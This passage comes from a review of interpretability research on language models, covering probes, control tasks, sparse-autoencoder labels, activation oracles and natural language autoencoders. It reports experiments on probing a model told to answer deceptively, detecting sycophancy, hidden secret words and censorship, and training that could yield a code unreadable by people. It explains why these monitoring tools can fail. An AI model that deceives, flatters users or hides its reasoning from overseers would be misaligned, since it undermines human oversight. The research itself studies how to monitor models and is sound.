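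In Klein's experiments, how much a probe relied on an unwanted property depended largely on the choice of training examples. Words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in ordinary positive and negative product reviews. Klein trained probes to detect negative reviews, using samples in which first-person wording went with negative opinions 90% of the time. Adding or removing a first-person reference then typically moved the probe's score by 12–17% of the gap between positive and negative reviews. Negation, which is more common in negative reviews, moved the score by only 5–6% after the same kind of training. When the training data had no such correlation, the consistent shift mostly disappeared.

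The effect can be much larger. Klein compared nine probes meant to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, all with statistically equivalent accuracy. Changing only a review's opinion of the food moved the probes' scores by 54–83% of the gap between their scores for good and bad service. Choosing probes by their performance on reviews where the two opinions conflict reduced the problem with little loss of accuracy, but this works only for confounding properties that someone has thought of.

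Other recent studies have found similar mixtures. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language learners' proficiency worked poorly on new collections of writing, apparently because they had relied on the texts' language and topic. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced probes to simpler components and found that some components counted towards "truthful" and against "toxic", so they may respond to neutral, factual wording. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also reports that accurate concept probes often rely heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept.

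### Control tasks and selectivity

An older worry was that a probe might learn its task from the training labels instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same throughout. If "cat" gets label 17, it has label 17 in every sentence. Nothing about grammar predicts these labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

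selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on grammar, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words.

The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is a strong clue to its part of speech.

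Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the distinction between learning a task and finding it in the activations makes no sense. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information:

I(label; activation) = H(label) − H(label | activation)

Here H is uncertainty about the labels, before and after someone sees the activation. A probe's errors give a lower limit on how much the activation reduces this uncertainty, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the labels than the sentence does. They also contain no less, because two different sentences almost never produce identical activations. It is therefore unsurprising when a probe finds this information.

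"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes measuring how much information a model's activations add to what the word alone reveals. For part of speech, the estimate for BERT, an early language model, was higher than the estimate for the word alone in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's activations added at most 12%.

Pimentel and colleagues are right about whether the information is present, but Hewitt and Liang were asking how much the probe must compute to extract it. Their question is more useful for language models, because researchers can record a model's activations completely. A brain recording loses most of the signal, so finding the information at all is already a result.

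Control tasks are an imperfect test of what a probe can learn by itself, because some of the ability to learn random labels may come from the model under study. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the language model got 74.48% of the random labels right, although other tests suggested that the probe could learn very little by itself.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to new settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when transferred to another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their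 controls, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC.

Control tasks can detect whether a probe is memorising, but not whether it has been labelled with the wrong property. A probe that detects obedience would do as badly on random labels as one that detects truth, so both could have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review of the field, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property.

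A high probe score also doesn't show how much a property matters to the model. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) therefore reverses the procedure and tries to rebuild the activations from a set of known properties, much as the fMRI story decoder predicts scans from text. This puts the properties' contributions on a common scale.

### Naming features afterwards

With sparse autoencoders, researchers don't have to choose the categories in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few of the thousands of available components. Researchers call these components features, and hope that each one corresponds to a recognisable concept. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training rewards only accurate rebuilding with few components, and would be just as successful if nobody could make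 sense of the features.

After a feature is found, a person or a language model looks at the passages where it is most active and writes a label for what they have in common. A second step scores the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to do this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In "simulation", a language model uses the label to predict how active the feature is at each token. In "detection", it uses the label to pick out the passages where the feature is active. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with some tokens marked and uses the label to judge whether the feature is active at those tokens.

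A wrong label can pass such a test if it correlates with what the feature responds to. Suppose a feature responds to the word "Mr", and its label is "Victorian fiction". In a test of 100 passages, the feature is active in 50, of which 45 come from Victorian novels, and inactive in the other 50, of which only 5 do. The label is right in 90 of the 100 passages, but it would fail on a newspaper that writes "Mr" in every story. Fuzzing might expose the mistake, because the label doesn't imply more activity at "Mr" than at the next word. A more direct check is to test Victorian passages without "Mr" and modern ones with it. Šekrst and Geld note that OpenAI researchers acknowledged the general problem when they introduced automatic labelling in 2023.

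### Labels from untrained networks

If labels describe what a model has learned, they should score worse on an untrained model. Earlier results from simple probes gave reason to doubt that they would. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network that received ELMo's representations of single words, compared with 97.2% from ELMo's trained first layer.

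Heap and colleagues ran this comparison for sparse autoencoders, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained new autoencoders on each trained model and on versions with random parameters, then had a language model label and score 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model they tested, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores were close to chance only for a control in which each word received a new random representation every time it appeared.

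A random network can do this because it still processes real text. If it always represents "river" by the same numbers, its random layers usually turn those numbers into another distinctive pattern, which an autoencoder can pick out. The label "the word 'river'" would be accurate, but it would not be evidence that the network had learned something about rivers.

Features from trained and random networks did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. Those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The trained models therefore probably contain more abstract features, but the average label score doesn't reflect this.

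Two earlier studies, one of single-layer language models and one of models that play chess, had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in their smallest models. They suggest that chess is different because its useful concepts may not be rare, whereas in language a rare word often corresponds to a specific concept. Later work has generally supported their caution. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which better scores on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks, and a 2026 study in which supposed "reasoning" features often responded to particular words.

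### Changing the state and watching what happens

Language models allow checks that are rarely possible with a brain. Researchers can record every activation, and they get practically the same numbers when they run the same text again, while a person's brain activity differs each time. They can compare a trained model with an untrained copy, which is impossible with a person. They can also change a chosen part of the model's internal state and observe the effect on the output. Doctors can stimulate brain tissue, but they can't set the activity of every neuron separately.

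Tiwari and colleagues used this last advantage to test whether a model uses the information that a truth probe reads. They gave Google's Gemma 2 factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They then ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how strongly the probe relied on them and, separately, by how strongly they influenced the model's answer. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common.

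Removing 16 to 54 of the shared features changed 13–27% of the model's answers, compared with about 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. Removing the probe-only features affected the probe's own score much more than removing the shared ones did. A probe can therefore give an accurate reading that depends partly on information the model hardly uses. The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only ones changed 8.5%.

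Evidence that a model uses a feature doesn't guarantee that the feature is labeled correctly. In one test with 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and it did not make the model more accurate. These features affect the answer, but they may encode a tendency to answer "True" rather than whether the statement is true.

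An intervention tests a feature's label better if the label predicts a specific result. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the feature had merely accompanied questions about geography, we would have no reason to expect Sacramento in particular.

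The features in this experiment came from a second model trained to imitate the first, so they may not match the first model's components exactly. But the original model produced the answer "Sacramento", so the result is hard to attribute to the imitation alone. The main drawback is that tracing the features behind a single answer takes considerable human effort, and a model in public use may produce billions of answers.

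## Language models that answer questions about another model's activations

A verbalizer accepts any question and answers in sentences, whereas a probe can answer only the question it was trained on. A researcher can therefore ask a verbalizer what a model is planning without first listing the possible plans. But the verbalizer has learned many facts of its own, so it can give a correct answer that depends little on the *target model*, the model whose activations it receives.

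### Putting an activation in place of a word

The simplest verbalizers need no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a general procedure for them. After the target model processes a phrase such as "Alexander the Great", researchers copy the activation at the last word from one layer. They then run a model, often the same one, on a prompt such as "Tell me facts about X". At a chosen layer, they replace the activation at X with the copied one and let the model continue writing. In the paper's example, activations from successive layers produced text about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great. The target model apparently combines the three words gradually.

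Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers that process the activation after this replacement can add information. If the output mentions Macedonia, the activation may have contained that fact, or it may have contained only Alexander's name and the second run added the rest.

SelfIE, another method from 2024, has a model interpret its own activations in much the same way, also without training. But an activation placed in the middle of a prompt is unlike the input a language model normally receives. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, LatentQA addresses this problem by training the verbalizer for the task. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) gave a target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by ordinary text. They had another language model write questions and answers about the instruction, then trained a copy of the target model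 to answer those questions from the target's activations.

*Activation Oracles* broadened the training to about a million examples. Some are the LatentQA questions, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest ask for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. A prompt might consist of a layer number, three question marks as placeholders, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the verbalizer's run, the software adds each activation v to the numbers h that represent its placeholder:

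new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the magnitudes of the two lists of numbers. The formula rescales v to the magnitude of h, so that activations from different layers have similar strength.

| Method | Training | What the verbalizer receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patchscopes | None | Usually one activation, in place of a word |
| SelfIE | None | One activation, in place of a word |
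| LatentQA | Questions about the target model's instructions | All the activations from one layer, one per token |
| Activation Oracles | The same questions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and prediction of nearby words | One or more activations from a stated layer, added to placeholders |

None of the four gives the verbalizer the text that the target model processed.

### Questions that need no activations

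Suppose someone has trained a target model on documents about a woman called Alice who comes from Peru. The model then processes the sentence "My name is Alice", and a researcher asks the verbalizer where Alice comes from. The answer "Peru" would convey *privileged information*, which is information available from the target model's internals but not from its input text alone. If the answer is "England", the verbalizer might have recovered the name from the activations and guessed the rest because it had learned that many Alices are English.

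*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example. Its definition is stricter because it also excludes any information that prompting the target model would reveal, but its experiments test the definition given here.

They first checked whether the tasks in earlier papers required privileged information. The six tasks included naming a country's currency, a product's maker and an athlete's sport. In one item, the target model processed a phrase about the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the verbalizer had to name the currency. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

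With Llama 3 as both target and verbalizer, LatentQA averaged 0.64 and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. Llama 3 also averaged 0.64 when given the input text and the question but no activations. With Ministral, LatentQA averaged 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27, while the model given only the text and the question averaged 0.68.

Patchscopes did poorly despite generous scoring. The researchers inserted each activation at every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted the item as correct if any resulting answer was right. The score was also unstable. When they reran the jobs one after another instead of in parallel, the Llama average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

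Despite the tie at 0.64, scores differed by task. The LatentQA verbalizer did better than the text-only model at naming athletes' sports (0.84 compared with 0.76) and worse at naming the countries that foods come from (0.45 compared with 0.58). The two tasks about athletes contain most of the questions, so counting every question equally would put LatentQA ahead, at about 0.71 to 0.66. That lead probably arises because LatentQA's training taught it to answer briefly, while the text-only model sometimes ran past the 20-token limit. It could also reflect privileged information. With Ministral, the text-only model is ahead either way.

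The verbalizer used the activations, which were its only source for the fact that the text was about New Zealand, so its output had high signal dependence. That would be a success for a brain decoder, whose purpose is to recover the sentence a person heard. But researchers who study a language model already have the sentence and want to know what the model has done with it.

The wording of the question can also influence the answer. In one test, Li and colleagues included a wrong answer in the question, stating that the official currency "must be" another country's. For the New Zealand coin, the LatentQA verbalizer replied that the currency "is indeed the Shekel".

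### Rebuilding the text first

If a verbalizer mainly recovers the input text, a system that answers questions using only the recovered text should score about as well. Li and colleagues built such a system. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model, which answered the questions without receiving any activations.

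With the activations for every token, the reconstructions were nearly word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 for overlap with the originals. They reproduced the phrase "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" exactly. With only the last token's activation, the best reconstruction model scored 13. It turned the same phrase into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", recovering the kind of sentence and the date but not the place.

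Answers based on the full reconstructions averaged 0.64 over the six tasks, the same as the LatentQA verbalizer's. Answers based on a single activation averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had many attempts at each item, and with only one it averaged about 0.1.

The activations thus contain enough of the input text to account for the verbalizers' scores on these tasks. A verbalizer could achieve the same scores by internally reconstructing the text and answering from it, an explanation researchers call *text inversion*. The results do not prove that verbalizers work this way.

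*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses text inversion deliberately. One model reconstructs the target model's input text from its activations, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction alone. A reader can compare the reconstruction with the real text to see whether an error arose in the reconstruction or in the answering. Because the method is designed to recover what the target model was given, it is less suited to finding out what the model added.

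### Giving the two models different facts

In the most revealing experiment, Li and colleagues gave the target and the verbalizer different knowledge, much as the facilitated communication tests showed the typist and the facilitator different pictures. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game, and used language models to write 500 biographies and interviews for each person.

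These profiles came in three versions. In the original version, the details suited the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the shuffled version, the researchers reassigned the details, so Aziz came from France and liked skiing. In the fantasy version, the names and details were made up, so Gravos Brixuna came from Veloria and his favourite sport was Zephyrball. The researchers trained a separate target model on each version but trained the verbalizer on none of them. The target then processed only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for".

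The LatentQA verbalizer named the right country for 72% of people in the original version, 3% in the shuffled version and none in the fantasy version. If it had been tested only on the original version, it would have seemed to be reading the target's knowledge, even though a text-only model that had never encountered these people got 36% right by guessing from their names.

Li and colleagues then scored the verbalizer's answers about the shuffled target once against the details the target had learned and once against the original details.

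| Detail | Matches what the target had learned | Matches the original profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 3% | 94% |
| Food | 3% | 17% |
| Drink | 0% | 3% |
| Music | 6% | 49% |
| Sport | 8% | 36% |
| Board game | 1% | 42% |

The target had learned that Aziz was from France, but the verbalizer gave the kind of answer that anyone might guess from his name. The verbalizer named the original countries less often when the target had been trained on them (72%) than when the target had learned the wrong ones (94%).

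Patchscopes appeared to recover 24% of the shuffled sports and 27% of the shuffled board games, probably because it made many attempts. When the researchers gave a text-only model the same number of attempts, it got 19% of each.

The zeros in the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The target had learned the facts and could correctly complete a sentence about where these people came from 86% of the time. But processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't require recalling a country, so the target may not have retrieved one, and a verbalizer can't report a fact that is missing from the activation. This would not explain the 94%, where the verbalizer gave definite answers that contradicted the target's training.

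The researchers also tried teaching the verbalizer about the fantasy world. They invented 200 people with at most ten options for each detail, taught the verbalizer about 160 of them, and tested it on the other 40. The LatentQA verbalizer now averaged 24%, about the same as a simple probe and above the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common options. When they replaced the target with a model that had learned nothing about any of these people, the taught verbalizer still averaged 27%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second test used people the verbalizer had learned about. Even so, the second result shows how easily someone could credit the target with what the verbalizer had learned.

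### Secrets that only the target has learned

A model computes its activations from the input text and its own parameters. A verbalizer that has the same parameters and can recover the text could in principle compute everything in the activations. Good evidence of privileged information therefore has to come from target models that have learned something the verbalizer has not.

*Activation Oracles* reports several such tests. In one, 20 copies of a model had each learned to give hints about a different secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original model. Given activations from prompts that did not mention the secret, it named the right word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that examined the models' internals.

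Text inversion can't explain this result, because the word was not in the text. The oracle's prior can't explain it either. If the oracle's answers didn't depend on which of the 20 models it was examining, it would be right at most 5% of the time on average, whatever words it favoured. At least some of the correct answers must have depended on the target.

The same paper includes a version of the invented-people test, with 100 people and shuffled details. For the open models, an untrained verbalizer got about 5% of the details right and the fully trained oracle about 14%. Often only three to five people shared a given detail, so always guessing the same one would usually score 3–5%. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle got 35% right, though the broader training made no clear difference for that model. Accuracy this low is of little practical use, but some of the information seems to have come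 from the target. The paper also cautions that the targets' knowledge was brittle, since they answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

Later work supports the basic claim. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which uses verbalizers trained by reconstruction, ran one text through three models with different secrets and got three different answers.

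Researchers can also subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt, which removes much of what the text contributes. *Activation Oracles* used this method with innocuous prompts to identify fine-tuned models, including ones trained to give risky financial advice. But a word that a verbalizer uses often can still match the correct answer by chance. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models whose training had nothing to do with that word. "Book" was the correct answer for one of the models tested, so its appearance there is much weaker evidence than a correct rare word would be.

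### Oracles with the activations removed

Models specially trained to hold one fixed secret may be unusually easy to read. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the published oracles on more ordinary models and got much weaker results.

One of their tests concerned topics that Qwen, a Chinese model, avoids discussing truthfully, such as the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it has learned the same facts. It detected censorship in 5 of 9 cases with activations and in 7 of 9 without them, which is a prior-only baseline. The sample is tiny, but the activations did not improve the oracle's score. The researchers suspect that the oracle's training had loosened the restrictions on what Qwen will say.

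Another test gave the oracle activations for identical words in different situations. The target worked on puzzles that either included all the necessary facts or left some out, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. The researchers took bland phrases from its reasoning about the complete puzzles, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete ones. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information in 59% of the complete puzzles and never identified what was actually missing. A probe trained on the same activations would help to show whether they contained the answer.

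A judge classified 49.4% of the oracle's answers as generic, such as that the target was "uncertain about its calculations", which is too vague to check. More specific answers were often *confabulations*, fluent statements that the evidence doesn't support. While the target was processing a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the target was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens. When the researchers asked which number the target was about to output in various arithmetic problems, the oracle repeatedly answered 10 or 12.

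The oracles did detect some things that the text didn't reveal. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" signal to the target's activations, too weak to change its writing noticeably. A language model that read the output found nothing unusual, but the oracle described thoughts of "the mysteries of the sea". The researchers suggest that fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may similarly add a constant signal to its activations. If so, the oracles' success with secret words shows that they can detect a persistent shift, but is weaker evidence that they can follow a model's reasoning from one step to the next.

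*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later version of the study, recommends a run without activations as a standard check.

### A better-trained oracle

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) replied in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that part of the problem was the scoring. Their co-authors include Karvonen, who led the original work on oracles, and Nanda, who worked on the critique. They found that the oracles often answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test for sycophancy (whether a model has bent its answer to please the user), this gave an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing. But the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability when it was the right answer, with an AUROC of 0.83. As with the decoder that always printed "water", the probabilities retained information that the printed answer lost.

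This does not fully answer the criticism, because Jakkli and colleagues had also measured AUROC and found at most 0.60 on their own, much smaller sycophancy test. An oracle can fail to report a concept that its input carries, as the default to "No" illustrates and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found. An answer that omits a concept is therefore not evidence that the concept is absent from the input.

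The number of activations an oracle receives also affects its answers. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it had only the last activation and 2.10 when it had the last 50. A language model that had the full text scored lower than 2.10.

They also changed the training to discourage text inversion. A language model split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle learned to answer them from the target's activations on the first part. Together with other changes, this raised the score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. One of these tests, like the one with the puzzles, presents identical words from different contexts, and the new oracle did considerably better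 on it.

It still confabulates often. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. The agreement rule kept answers for 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right. But agreement shows only that an answer is stable, since an oracle that replied "10" to every arithmetic problem would also pass the test.

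In their most direct test of privileged information, Bauer and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on the same tasks, giving it the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they ran the comparison only briefly, early in the project, and do not regard it as strong evidence. The copy has the same parameters as the target, so it can compute much the same activations by reading the text. If the result holds up, then for monitoring an unmodified model, an oracle would have no advantage over a model trained to read the text. The oracle could still help to establish what a particular activation contains, or to examine a model trained differently from the oracle, as in the secret-word tests.

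## Written explanations judged by how well they rebuild an activation

Training a verbalizer on questions and answers requires already knowing the answers, which rules out most questions about what a model is planning or suspecting. The *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, can be trained without known answers. One language model describes an activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores.

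Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA learns to rebuild activations from a more restricted form, but it uses a few short passages of English instead of a list of features that somebody has to label.

### From activation to text and back

Training starts with guesses about what an activation contains. The researchers cut a passage off at a random point, for example in the middle of a name in a history of Korea ("the Annals of the Jos"). Claude Opus 4.5, which sees the text but not the activation, lists the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For this passage, it wrote that the name had to continue as "Joseon Dynasty" and that the text was a formal historical chronicle.

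The researchers pair each list with the target model's activation at the last token of the same passage, then train two copies of the target model on these pairs. The verbalizer learns to write the list from the activation. The *reconstructor*, which ends at the layer the activation came from, learns to produce the activation from the list. Without this "warm start", the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word.

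In the next stage, the verbalizer writes its own explanations. The reconstructor turns each one into a rebuilt activation ĥ, and the explanation earns

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, and both lists of numbers are scaled to the same overall size. Reinforcement learning makes explanations with higher rewards more likely, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new explanations.

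To keep the text readable, a penalty lowers the reward as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. Without this penalty, training could produce a code that the two models can use but people can't read. In some early runs without a warm start, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

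FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the NLA) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.60 and the NLA's error is 0.18, the FVE is 0.70. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it doesn't even require the text to be related in meaning to the activation.

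### From a good score to a true description

Anthropic presented the method as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text. A reader who takes a high-scoring explanation as a report of what the model was thinking relies on something like this argument:

1. The reconstructor receives only the text, so anything in its output that is specific to this activation came through the text.
2. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text contains enough information to pick that activation out from others.
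3. Text that picks out an activation does so by making true statements about it.
4. True statements about an activation reveal what it does in the model, such as why the model gives a certain answer.

Šekrst and Geld object to treating a text as a true description of an activation just because it picks out the activation well enough to allow a good reconstruction. They imagine an explanation which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

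Šekrst and Geld accept that words about a state's purpose can affect the reconstruction. But the verbalizer is scored on how close those words bring the rebuilt activation to the original, and a false statement can bring it just as close as a true one.

The reconstructor can even identify an activation from a false statement. Suppose a verbalizer writes "dogs" whenever a text is about baking, and "trains" whenever it is about dogs. Because the reconstructor trains on these explanations, it will learn to rebuild baking activations from the word "dogs". The score could be excellent even though every statement is false. The penalty for drifting from the warm start discourages this code if the verbalizer began by writing "baking", but helps preserve it if the verbalizer began by writing "dogs".

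### Starting from false statements

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment that tested this possibility. The experimenters used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only Claude's initial guesses.

In one version, every guess ended with a call to destroy Carthage, in the style of the Roman senator Cato. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its explanations. The sentence disappeared completely in fewer than 100 of the 780 steps of reinforcement learning. In another version, Claude worked praise of Carthage into its descriptions, so the praise was harder to separate from the useful content. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city.

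These results suggest that an irrelevant opinion in the initial guesses will disappear during training. This is probably because explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a remark that is the same for every activation uses up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

False statements can carry information about the activation, though, because they can vary with it. In the third version, the experimenters told Claude to identify the relevant features and then write something related but false. For text advertising a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

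| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as "plausible" if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the passage Qwen had read. Nobody could check the claims against Qwen's processing. The verbalizer that began with false guesses ended up with 99.3% implausible claims and almost the same FVE as the normal one, so FVE can't be used to distinguish an NLA that is usually wrong from one that is almost always wrong. In the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims also fell as the reconstruction improved.

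The false explanations may have worked because they were partly true. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to make everything up, and an NLA trained only on the part of each guess about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. If this is why they worked, a high FVE mostly shows that the text identifies the last few words, and the rest of the text adds little to the score. Alternatively, the claims may have been wrong in a consistent way that the reconstructor could learn, as with "dogs" for baking.

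The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. Even its normal NLA produced much less truthful explanations than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, so a larger NLA might depend less on its initial guesses.

The philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar problem in translation. A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit". Quine argued that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say and do and still disagree. The two NLAs are like rival manuals that fit the same activations about equally well. Quine thought no further evidence about the speakers' behaviour would settle which manual was right, but researchers can check an NLA's claims against the text, or change the activation and observe the model.

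### How many of the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check individual claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA against the text the model had read. The text supported 64% of claims about general themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about specific details. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage.

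They therefore recommend reading the explanations for themes, especially themes that recur at neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true. But recurrence isn't an independent check, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text and go through the same verbalizer, so any bias in the verbalizer could recur too.

Deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was noisy. This seems to suggest that the reward favours truth, but deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld argue that closeness to the subject explains both results. Naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still brings the rebuilt activation nearer to the original. If the reward strongly favoured true claims, false ones should also have become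 rarer during training, but their share stayed about the same.

In experiments on three open models, Lek and colleagues found that their index of unsupported claims and writing faults usually rose with FVE during training, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and judged 76–93% of the claims unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet when another language model received only an explanation, it picked the text's real continuation out of ten options 97–99% of the time.

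One example shows how an explanation can be both useful and wrong. The text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the performer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the passage was giving someone's real name, so a reader could predict what kind of text came next, but the three different names it offered were all wrong.

Training time affects both FVE and the share of unsupported claims, so their correlation doesn't prove that rewarding reconstruction causes false claims. Lek and colleagues provide better evidence by changing the reward. They point out that the ordinary reward ignores some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and an explanation correctly says "horizontal". This rules out two directions but doesn't improve the best single guess, because left and right cancel out. The average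 squared error is 2 with or without the explanation, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" is now enough to identify the original as "right", so it earns a reward. Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. Most scores for usefulness changed little. The reward therefore seems to affect how many unfounded claims an NLA makes, but most claims were still unsupported or contradicted for all three models.

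### True accounts against near copies

Readers often need to know whether a particular claim in an explanation is right. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a reconstructor can be used to check this. The study took explanations of activations from 40 conversations and used a released NLA's reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each candidate explanation, and the judge's choice was the candidate whose rebuilt activation was closer to the original.

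The correct explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. Against a copy of itself with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it won only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations in this test, the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the judge may have done no better than chance. The altered explanations also worked as well as the originals for picking out the matching activation from a set of 40.

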